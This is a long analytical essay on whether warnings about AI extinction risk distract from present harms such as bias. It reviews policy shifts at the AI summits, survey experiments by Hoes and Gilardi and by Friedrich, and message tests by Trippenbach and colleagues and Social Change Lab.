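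Over the next fifteen months, governments lost interest in warnings about AI risk. After a smaller meeting in Seoul, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with more than 1,000 participants. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a turn towards adoption and investment, with safety largely gone from the official documents. President Emmanuel Macron announced that France had secured more than €109 billion in investment commitments. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

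Some of the ethics agenda returned in Paris. The 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the final declaration promised to widen access to AI, limit its environmental impact and study its effects on jobs, but they agreed on few concrete actions. The United States reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity and diversity, and refused to sign. Britain also refused, saying the text was vague on global governance and weak on national security. This time safety campaigners felt shut out. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", the phrase civil society groups had used about Bletchley.

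Three days after the Paris summit closed, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's announcement, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 list of priorities.

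Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, linked the change to Britain's wish to stay close to the Trump administration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told him that a range of harms might now go unaddressed. Meyer also thought the renamed institute was dropping loss of control as a concern. Ten days after the renaming, however, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee that dangers might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. He told her that other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, dealt with bias, so the division of labour from Bletchley now existed within one ministry.

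The timing makes it hard to blame extinction talk directly for the change. The institute took on bias when ministers were most willing to discuss extinction, and dropped it after they had turned to security and growth. It kept other present harms that belong to policing and national security, such as fraud and child abuse images, whereas bias had become politically awkward in Washington.

This does not rule out a weaker version of the distraction hypothesis. The government justified the narrower remit by saying that the institute would study "the most serious risks", and safety campaigners had spent two years persuading governments to rank AI's dangers by severity. Ranking them this way may have made bias easier to drop. But ministers who wanted to please an American administration hostile to diversity programmes would probably have found another justification.

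India hosted the next summit in February 2026. According to TIME (2026), hundreds of thousands of people attended the event, part of a series that governments had started in order to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that 89 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration on skills, access, trustworthy and energy-efficient systems, and economic growth. The United States signed this one. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that AI companies separately made voluntary commitments to publish anonymised usage data and improve testing.

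Critics of the Bletchley summit were also dissatisfied with the one in New Delhi. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the agenda "AI-industry approved" in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reported Amnesty International's complaint that governments had made no concrete commitments to stop harmful uses of AI, while continuing to use it for predictive policing, biometric surveillance and welfare administration. Both organisations had signed the 2023 letter. If talk of extinction had been the main obstacle to action on these harms, they could have expected more from summits that had moved on from it. Three summits with three different hosts are weak evidence, but industrial policy seems to be a more persistent obstacle than talk of extinction.

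### Five kinds of evidence from 2023

Late in 2023 Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the safety side, tried to find out whether attention to existential risk had taken anything away from efforts to address present harms. He noticed that people on both sides asserted an answer without looking for data. His evidence covers only the first months after the open letters.

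Grunewald began with policy. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, the main American measure since the letters, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy, though a bill is much weaker evidence than a law. He counted Bletchley as some evidence of crowding out, but gave it less weight than the executive order because an international meeting has reason to concentrate on global dangers, much as environmental summits discuss climate change more than litter.

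He then turned to Google searches from January 2022 onwards. In simplified form, his model was:

interest in a topic = a + b × interest in existential risk + c × interest in AI generally + other causes

The number b is the effect Grunewald wanted to estimate, in standard deviations, a measure of how much each series usually varies. For most topics he could not distinguish it from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender. Grunewald named copyright, with an estimate of −0.3, as the possible exception. He might have added the search topic "AI ethics". Its estimate was about −0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to −0.02, which is a small effect in the direction the critics feared.

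The model works only if the "other causes" are unrelated to those that raise interest in existential risk. If senators held a televised hearing on both bias and extinction, searches for both would go up, and the model would wrongly attribute the extra interest in bias to the talk of extinction. Grunewald accepted that his model was inaccurate for this kind of reason and called the result weak evidence.

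His third piece of evidence was ethics advocates' Twitter followings. Advocates seemed to gain followers faster during and after the burst of extinction coverage, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump. But a public quarrel can attract followers to everyone involved, and the new followers may have come for the argument about extinction. The increase also doesn't mean that anyone fixed a biased system.

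The funding figures are more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In her London speech, Harris also announced that ten philanthropies had made an initial commitment of $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Grunewald noted that the pledge had no timeline and that foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so a change of mood in May might not have affected their budgets by autumn. His detailed table also covered only two foundations, both long-standing supporters of ethics groups.

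Finally, Grunewald considered environmentalism. People who reject the distraction hypothesis sometimes point out that campaigners against overfishing don't accuse climate scientists of distracting the public. Grunewald was sympathetic to their side but had doubts about this argument. He thought some conservationists did complain that climate change took all the attention, and that air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, might deserve more of it. Deaths from air pollution had fallen as a share of all deaths, but that could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction. The comparison therefore doesn't settle the question about AI.

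He concluded that the five strands of evidence together gave "some reason to think" that attention to existential risk had not so far reduced attention or resources for present harms. He also came to doubt that the question mattered much. He argued that people would stop debating distraction if they agreed on how large the risks were. This is probably too hopeful, because they would still have to choose what to tell the public.

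### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, drew on Grunewald's findings when they set out the critics' case as a formal argument. They reconstructed it from press articles and blog posts, including the *Nature* editorial:

1. Talk of existential risk (a) increases hype and investment in AI, (b) lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, (c) leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and (d) leads politicians to concentrate legislation on future AI.
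2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

If both premises are true, it follows that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For each effect in the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains this better, since it excited investors and frightened safety researchers at the same time. They answer the point about executives by noting that academics and civil society figures also signed the extinction statement, and that business leaders have long had a strong voice in policy. They add that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. This comparison supports their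 case less than they suppose, because critics allege that AI companies found a danger they could profit from advertising.

They find little evidence that companies steer debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. A company that talked about extinction to avoid discussing present harms would also risk frightening voters into demanding immediate regulation.

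Swoboda and colleagues have newer evidence on legislation than Grunewald. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The signed bills are good evidence that concern about catastrophic risk did not stop California from legislating on present harms. The veto is weaker evidence than Swoboda and colleagues suggest, because legislators had already spent time passing the catastrophic-risk bill, and critics could say they should have spent it on something else. For grants to ethics groups, Swoboda and colleagues still rely on Grunewald's figures from 2023.

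They reject the second premise because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They concede that "some" distraction is possible. For example, an organisation worried about bias might spend its money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Overall they judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", though it could still be true. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but readers can check their reasoning.

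Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London, start instead from present harms. They describe a "visibility gap between real-world consequences and speculative risks", in which researchers had documented many harms from large AI models but the most prominent international meetings concentrated on catastrophe. To make the documented harms easier to see, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories, affecting individuals, society and the biosphere. These ranged from discriminatory outputs and privacy violations to the exploitation of labour and natural resources.

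The review shows how much research officials could have drawn on. It is weaker evidence of a gap in policymakers' attention, because it did not measure how much attention they gave to each kind of harm. Many of the papers it covered had not been peer reviewed, and its search ended in 2023. The Bletchley summit supports the claim about prominent meetings, but Biden's executive order counts against extending that claim to policy in general. Even where a gap exists, talk of extinction may not have caused it. Governments have often neglected people with little power, and Crawford and Calo were already making a similar complaint in 2016.

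### The missing comparison

Neither side can settle the matter by showing that attention to present harms went up or down. The effect of the extinction message is a difference between two quantities:

effect = attention to present harms with the message − attention without it

Nobody can observe how much coverage there would have been without the letters. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles a month on biased algorithms before the open letters and 150 afterwards. The letters could still have either reduced or increased coverage. If ChatGPT alone would have raised the figure to 170, the letters reduced it by 20 articles a month. If ChatGPT alone would have raised it to only 130, the letters increased it by 20.

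In Grunewald's data, for example, interest in copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the burst of extinction coverage, yet his model estimated that the coverage reduced interest. Both can be true if something else, such as artists' anger at image generators, raised interest by more than the coverage lowered it. Grunewald acknowledged this possibility.

Laws and grants raise the same difficulty. Without the warnings about catastrophe, Biden might have issued a stronger order on discrimination, or he might have issued none. The Ford Foundation might have increased its grants because AI was suddenly in the news, or because it feared that extinction was getting too much of the coverage. In the second case, the extra money would be a response to distraction, so it would be a mistake to count it as evidence against distraction.

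Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by comparing newspapers or legislatures that had followed similar trends before the extinction warnings but then gave them very different amounts of attention. They would still need to explain why the attention differed, since an editor who ignores extinction may also be unusually interested in bias. For individual readers, a survey experiment can provide the missing comparison, as Hoes and Gilardi's did for headlines about extinction.

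## An experiment on whether extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people take AI's present harms less seriously. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total and found no consistent sign of distraction, although one experiment came close to showing it.

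### What people read and rated

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced their samples by gender and political ideology. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

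In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. This made it more likely that any difference between the groups would come from the headlines' subject, not from some being more lurid than others.

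Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated "capability", meaning how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem in the statement. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be. So in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years (likelihood) and how significant it would be if it occurred (impact). Study 3 included all three ratings.

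The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to find a pattern in the results and then present it as their prediction.

### How the ratings moved

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. Gilardi summed this up in a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, by saying that people were "much more worried about present risks".

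That claim goes a little beyond what the questions measured. Someone can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it more than anything else, just as many people fear plane crashes more than car crashes, even though they know car crashes are more common. The likelihood question also had a ten-year limit, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 would have rated it unlikely. If people rate human extinction and biased software as about equally significant, some of them are probably not using the scale literally.

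The effects of the headlines are better evidence because they come from comparing groups that answered the same questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
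| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A change of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the other 72 staying where they were. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is 7% of the full range, a modest but real shift for a few minutes' reading.

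The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The 0.00 entries are rounded and mean that p was below 0.005.

The adjusted figure accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three tests would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). After the adjustment, the headlines still clearly raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm on both five-point scales, but the evidence was weaker on the ten-point scale.

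Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, but only the estimate of 0.18 in Study 1 remains significant after adjustment. The six are also not independent, because some come from the same people answering similar questions.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which is roughly what we would expect if extinction headlines distract individual readers. After reading five items about the end of humanity, a person may find an unfair loan decision less serious by comparison, even if they think it just as likely as before. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, but it is hardly different from 0.049. If Hoes and Gilardi had stopped there, they would have had some evidence for distraction.

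The researchers ran Study 3 partly to check whether their earlier results would replicate, and this one did not. The estimate was +0.11 (p = 0.45). The two studies' estimates differ by more than half a point. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large in a single comparison, but it is less surprising among 69 comparisons. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each Study 2 participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harm, while Study 3 participants rated all of them.

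### How much distraction the studies could have missed

According to the paper's title, existential risk narratives "do not distract". In the text, Hoes and Gilardi conclude more cautiously that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. The title's claim is stronger, because a study can fail to find an effect that exists.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large an effect could have escaped them. A p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.76 standard errors from zero, the standard error being a measure of how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. For the impact of immediate harms in Study 3:

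standard error ≈ 0.11 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.15

95% range ≈ 0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.15) ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

Study 3 therefore makes a fall as large as 0.42 implausible, at least for Americans who read headlines of this kind. It is compatible with either a fall of 0.15 or a rise of 0.35. To show that there is no meaningful effect, researchers have to decide beforehand on the largest fall that would be too small to matter, then show that the plausible range excludes anything larger. Hoes and Gilardi did not set up their test that way.

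A one-time fall of 0.15 on a ten-point scale would matter little. But participants saw five headlines in one sitting, while someone who follows the news may see hundreds of such headlines in a year. The experiment doesn't show whether the effects would add up or wear off.

Other evidence suggests that short texts rarely change opinions much. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date. UC Merced reports that people who read that the breakthrough was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date. Views on retraining and basic income also hardly changed. If reading that AI might take people's jobs within two years has so little effect on worry about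 jobs, it is not surprising that headlines about extinction have little effect on worry about bias. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did change beliefs about existential harm, however, so their result is more informative than if the headlines had had no effect at all.

### The messages nobody read

For a campaigner, the experiment's most important limit is that no group read headlines about both extinction and present harms. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction headlines with no headlines, but campaigns and newspapers usually present the two subjects side by side or as competing priorities.

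A message about extinction could be harmless by itself and still weaken a message about bias that appears next to it. Suppose researchers ask four groups how serious biased software is, on a ten-point scale, and get these averages:

| | No message on bias | Message on bias |
|---|---|---|
| No message on extinction | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Message on extinction | 6.1 | 6.2 |

Without the message on bias, the message on extinction raises concern by 0.1. With it, the message on extinction lowers concern by 0.3. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

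(6.2 − 6.5) − (6.1 − 6.0) = −0.4

These numbers are invented, but if they were real, an experiment with only the left-hand column would find no distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had a group for every cell except the bottom right, where readers see both warnings, as in a joint campaign. A positive interaction is just as possible, if readers take the two warnings as evidence of one pattern of carelessness.

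The experiment also did not test priority framing. As far as Hoes and Gilardi describe them, the headlines presented extinction as a danger but did not include a claim that bias was trivial by comparison. Mentioning extinction may well have different effects from ranking it above everything else, and critics of the safety side object most strongly to the ranking. A test of the coalition and priority messages for an audit bill, for example, would need at least one group for each message and questions about the bill as well as the harms.

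In the press release, Gilardi said public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'" and that people needed to appreciate both immediate and future challenges. That may be good advice, but the experiment only partly supports it, because it shows only that messages about one subject did not consistently weaken beliefs about the other.

Only a new experiment could show whether these results still hold. All the data come from the first half of 2024, well before the extinction warnings of September 2026, by which time AI had become far more capable and familiar. People who have already made up their minds may be harder to distract, or they may have learned to associate one of the two warnings with a political side, so that hearing it puts them off the other.

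### Worries that go together

According to the distraction hypothesis, people who worry more about extinction worry less about bias. Its opponents often suggest that one worry increases the other. A driver who learns that a carmaker hid a fault in its brakes will probably trust its airbags less too. Similarly, a reader who learns that AI companies may lose control of their products could become readier to believe that those products discriminate.

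The best evidence for this in Hoes and Gilardi's data is the 0.18 rise in AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm. But the control group had read nothing, so reading any news about AI may have caused part of the rise. The rise was also smaller and less certain in Study 3.

Daniel Friedrich argued that the two concerns complement each other, based on a much smaller survey he ran in October 2023 as a four-week project for an AI governance course. BlueDot, which runs the course, published a summary. Friedrich asked 82 students about AI safety and about bias, varying which subject came first. Those who answered the safety questions first reported more support for policies against bias, with a standardised effect of 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Asking about safety first did not lower concern about bias on any of his three measures, which were the problem's perceived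 significance, support for policy and support for research funding. Asking about bias first did not lower concern about safety either. Friedrich concluded that in public communication the two causes look like "memetic allies, rather than rivals", meaning that the ideas help each other spread.

One advantage of his design over Hoes and Gilardi's is that every student considered both subjects. But he made six comparisons (three measures in two directions), and only one was significant. Even if order had no effect, six independent comparisons would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). With about forty students for each order, the survey could also easily have missed a moderate amount of distraction. And because people like to be consistent, a student who has just agreed that AI is dangerous may feel committed to supporting the next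 AI rule on the form. That pressure wouldn't affect someone who reads about the two subjects in different newspapers a week apart.

Friedrich also found that students who were more concerned about safety tended to be more concerned about bias, with a correlation of 0.28, so each concern accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. With 82 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.07 and 0.47.

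Larger surveys also find that AI worries are correlated. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combined eight concerns, including an AI doctor recommending cancer treatment, losing one's job and scam calls, into a single scale. Its reliability score was 0.87 out of 1, which means people worried about one item were usually worried about the rest. Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups. The two findings are compatible because distinct worries can still rise and fall together, and because the three concerns named above would all count as immediate risks.

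A correlation between people's concern about bias and their concern about extinction does not show that raising one concern will raise the other. Suppose one person rates the danger of bias at 8 and of extinction at 6, while another rates them at 4 and 2. An extinction campaign then changes the first person's ratings to 7 and 8 and the second person's to 3 and 4. The campaign has reduced both people's concern about bias, but the correlation is as strong as before because the first person still gives higher ratings for both dangers.

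Such a correlation could come from a general tendency to worry, and there is some evidence of one. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted 5,255 American adults from a Pew Research Center survey into four groups by their views on AI's risks. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding and phone use. Reading about AI is unlikely to make anyone more afraid of speeding drivers. Rafe and colleagues attribute the pattern to worldviews that shape how people see all kinds of risks, though some people may also give high answers to any question about danger.

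The correlation is still useful to campaigners because it suggests that people who worry about extinction and people who worry about bias overlap, so a joint campaign would not have to unite two hostile groups. It doesn't show which message campaigners should send them.

### When worry stays put and attention moves

Psychologists have a more general version of the substitution idea, the "finite pool of worry", in which concern about one problem shrinks as other worries grow. The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 British residents about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change on four measures, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, how serious they thought it was for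 themselves and their families, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale.

People thought climate change was as serious as before, but over roughly the same period the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

The survey had no control group, and climate protests and Australian wildfires may have offset some of the pandemic's effect. Evensen and colleagues also suggest that climate change had become a settled concern for many people since the 2008 recession, when earlier research found that economic worries displaced it. Bias in software is a less familiar subject and might be easier to displace. The broader evidence is mixed, according to *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health.

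If AI follows the same pattern, Hoes and Gilardi could be right about beliefs while the critics are right about attention. A participant's rating of biased hiring software as likely and harmful measures her concern, but not its salience, meaning how often she thinks about it or whether it would affect her vote.

The critics' main claims were seldom about individual readers. The argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed from the press is about investment, company executives and legislators, and a survey of the public cannot test claims about any of those. As late as November 2026, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argued that when public debate turns to whether a future system might escape control, questions about data ownership and resource extraction "are systematically pushed to the side". Even if all of Hoes and Gilardi's participants kept their views on data ownership,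 newspapers and parliaments could still be pushing such questions aside.

At least one prominent critic has given up both versions of the distraction argument. When the study came out, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that events since Biden's executive order had not supported the claim about coalitions either.

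Even if worrying about extinction makes people worry more about bias, the two causes may still compete for their time, because someone who cares about both may have only one evening free for a public meeting. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their 19 outcomes, but their article concentrates on beliefs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) look at action more directly and argue that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation.

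## Message tests of 2025 and 2026: which harms move people to act, and in what order

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 American adults which of a set of short warnings about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. Messages about extinction also came last in a larger British trial in March 2026, but environmental harm came first and jobs ranked well below it.

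Some campaigners have concluded from these results that they should open with present harms. They may be right, but a campaigner who opens with jobs still has to decide whether to mention extinction afterwards.

### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling or best-worst scaling, avoids a common problem with rating scales, where people often rate everything near the top.

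The jobs theme had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did well, and their scores were close together, which suggests that the theme works regardless of wording. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Respondents tended to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, though much of the mental health theme's low score came from a single message about an AI that "was a good therapist" until it made the user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero.

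Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. These results are a little less uniform than the abstract's claim that it was the worst theme "across all demographics". People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and people aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. Trump voters were among the few who responded well to messages about weapons.

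The winning themes were harms that people can easily imagine happening to their own families, which describes only some of the ethics agenda. Inequality, the theme closest to that agenda, also did poorly, so the results hardly show that ethics messages work better than safety messages. Trippenbach and colleagues had no separate theme for surveillance or biased software, but they write that stories of AI bias, like stories of extinction, may seem far removed from a person's daily life.

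All four authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. Jai Bhambra is at the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie is at the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They say early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that theme fail. But they present the test as validation of a strategy that they also argue for on other grounds and that their employers could carry out.

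### What a best-worst score can show

On the scale that Trippenbach and colleagues use, a score of zero means that people chose a message as best and worst about equally often. The simplest formula with this property is:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

Suppose ten people each see the same four messages once and vote like this:

| Message | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
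|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 4 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |

Ten people cast ten "best" votes and ten "worst" votes, so the four scores must add up to zero, and one message's score can rise only if another's falls.

The scores therefore rank the messages without showing how well any of them works. The jobs message might persuade 40% of readers to sign a petition and the extinction message 30%, or the figures might be 4% and 3%. The votes could be the same either way, even though both messages would be ten times as effective in the first case. The data show only that people preferred other messages to those about abstract risks, so Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such risks "fail to mobilize concern or action from the general public".

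A message's rank also depends on which other messages are tested with it. Environmental harm was not one of the six themes. If it had been included and proved popular, it would have taken some of the "best" votes that went to jobs.

A more basic limit of the method is that respondents must choose one message over another in every question, so their answers can't show whether the two kinds of warning are allies. A respondent might read about a chatbot that encouraged a child to harm himself, and then find it easier to believe that companies could lose control of a more powerful system. If she chooses the message about the child as the most compelling, her vote looks the same as that of someone who thinks the risk of extinction is nonsense.

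A message that persuades one reader in twenty to volunteer every weekend but bores the other nineteen would score badly on average in a test like this one, even though that one reader may be the person a campaign most needs. Trippenbach and colleagues accept elsewhere in the paper that different people need different messages. Using a survey that the Seismic Foundation ran in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, they identify two groups that seem especially ready to act. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a great deal and worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians", who are somewhat older and better off, vote, sign petitions and worry about climate change. World Guardians are almost twice as likely as the average respondent to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, and 57% worry about AI making decisions in warfare. A warning about catastrophe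 might suit them quite well, but the groups come from the earlier survey, so we can't tell from it how World Guardians would have voted on the 18 messages.

Even the winning theme, jobs, may not lead people to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way might choose the jobs message as the most compelling of four and then sign up for a course instead of writing to a senator.

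### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. The second is exponential growth bias, a tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. People with this bias will find it unrealistic that AI could improve itself enormously within a few years. The third is the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when we can relate it to ourselves. An AI takeover is hard to relate to because nobody has lived through one and most people know the idea from films.

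They admit that they are extending these theories from other subjects and have no experiments showing that they apply to warnings about AI.

The explanation about death fits poorly with some of their other evidence. They compared Google searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" between August 2021 and September 2025. The extinction statement of May 2023 produced a small peak in searches for "AI extinction". News coverage of people who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots produced much larger peaks in searches for "AI suicide", especially in August 2025, after the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero until then, rose at the same time. People searched for these stories even though they were about death. It matters that the death was someone else's and that a parent can easily imagine it, but that means the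 self-reference effect explains most of the difference.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, is another awkward case. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as an example of media that mobilised the public, yet nuclear war is about as deadly a subject as there is. They reply in a footnote that the danger wasn't abstract in 1983. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of people remembered cities burning in the Second World War. This is a reasonable answer, and it implies that warnings about AI catastrophe could start to work once people have something real to compare them with.

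A danger may not have to be real to move people, as long as it is vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an older study in which the most compelling story had an identifiable victim, killed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was also the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. If that result holds up, extinction messages may do badly because they describe humanity in general instead of a particular person, and better writing could fix some of that.

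Length may matter as well. Most people already know what it would mean to lose a job, but an argument about losing control of AI needs explaining, which is hard to do in a sentence or two. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an evening at Harvard with a talk and a two-sided conversation. Afterwards, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went ahead unimpeded, had risen from 50% to 70%. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. This audience had chosen to come and was already very worried, and the survey asked about beliefs and priorities, not actions. The study therefore shows that the argument can persuade interested listeners over an evening, but not that it would persuade people who look at a campaign leaflet for a few seconds.

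### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tried to get closer to measuring action. It described its trial in a July 2026 ZNetwork article, *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*. The lab tested 3,467 people's responses to 11 arguments on subjects such as surveillance, algorithmic bias, job losses and human extinction. AI's environmental impacts were "the strongest predictor of willingness to act". Job losses ranked much lower, although people mention them most often without prompting, and extinction came last.

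A second-hand summary gives scores on an index of willingness to act: environmental harm 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The lab's article confirms where environmental harm, jobs and extinction rank but gives no scores, so the numbers are provisional.

Even if the scores are accurate, they are easy to misread. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab rescaled its results so that the strongest argument set the maximum. In that case, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on a warning about extinction. If the index divides each argument's effect by the largest effect, the environmental and extinction arguments would score 100 and 14 whether they persuaded an extra 10 and 1.4 people in every hundred to sign a petition, or only 2 and 0.28. Like the best-worst scores, the index shows which argument did better but not whether any of them did well.

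According to the same summary, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence of mobilisation than a vote for the most compelling message. But we can't tell from a total for all participants which argument prompted the signatures, or how many people would have signed anyway.

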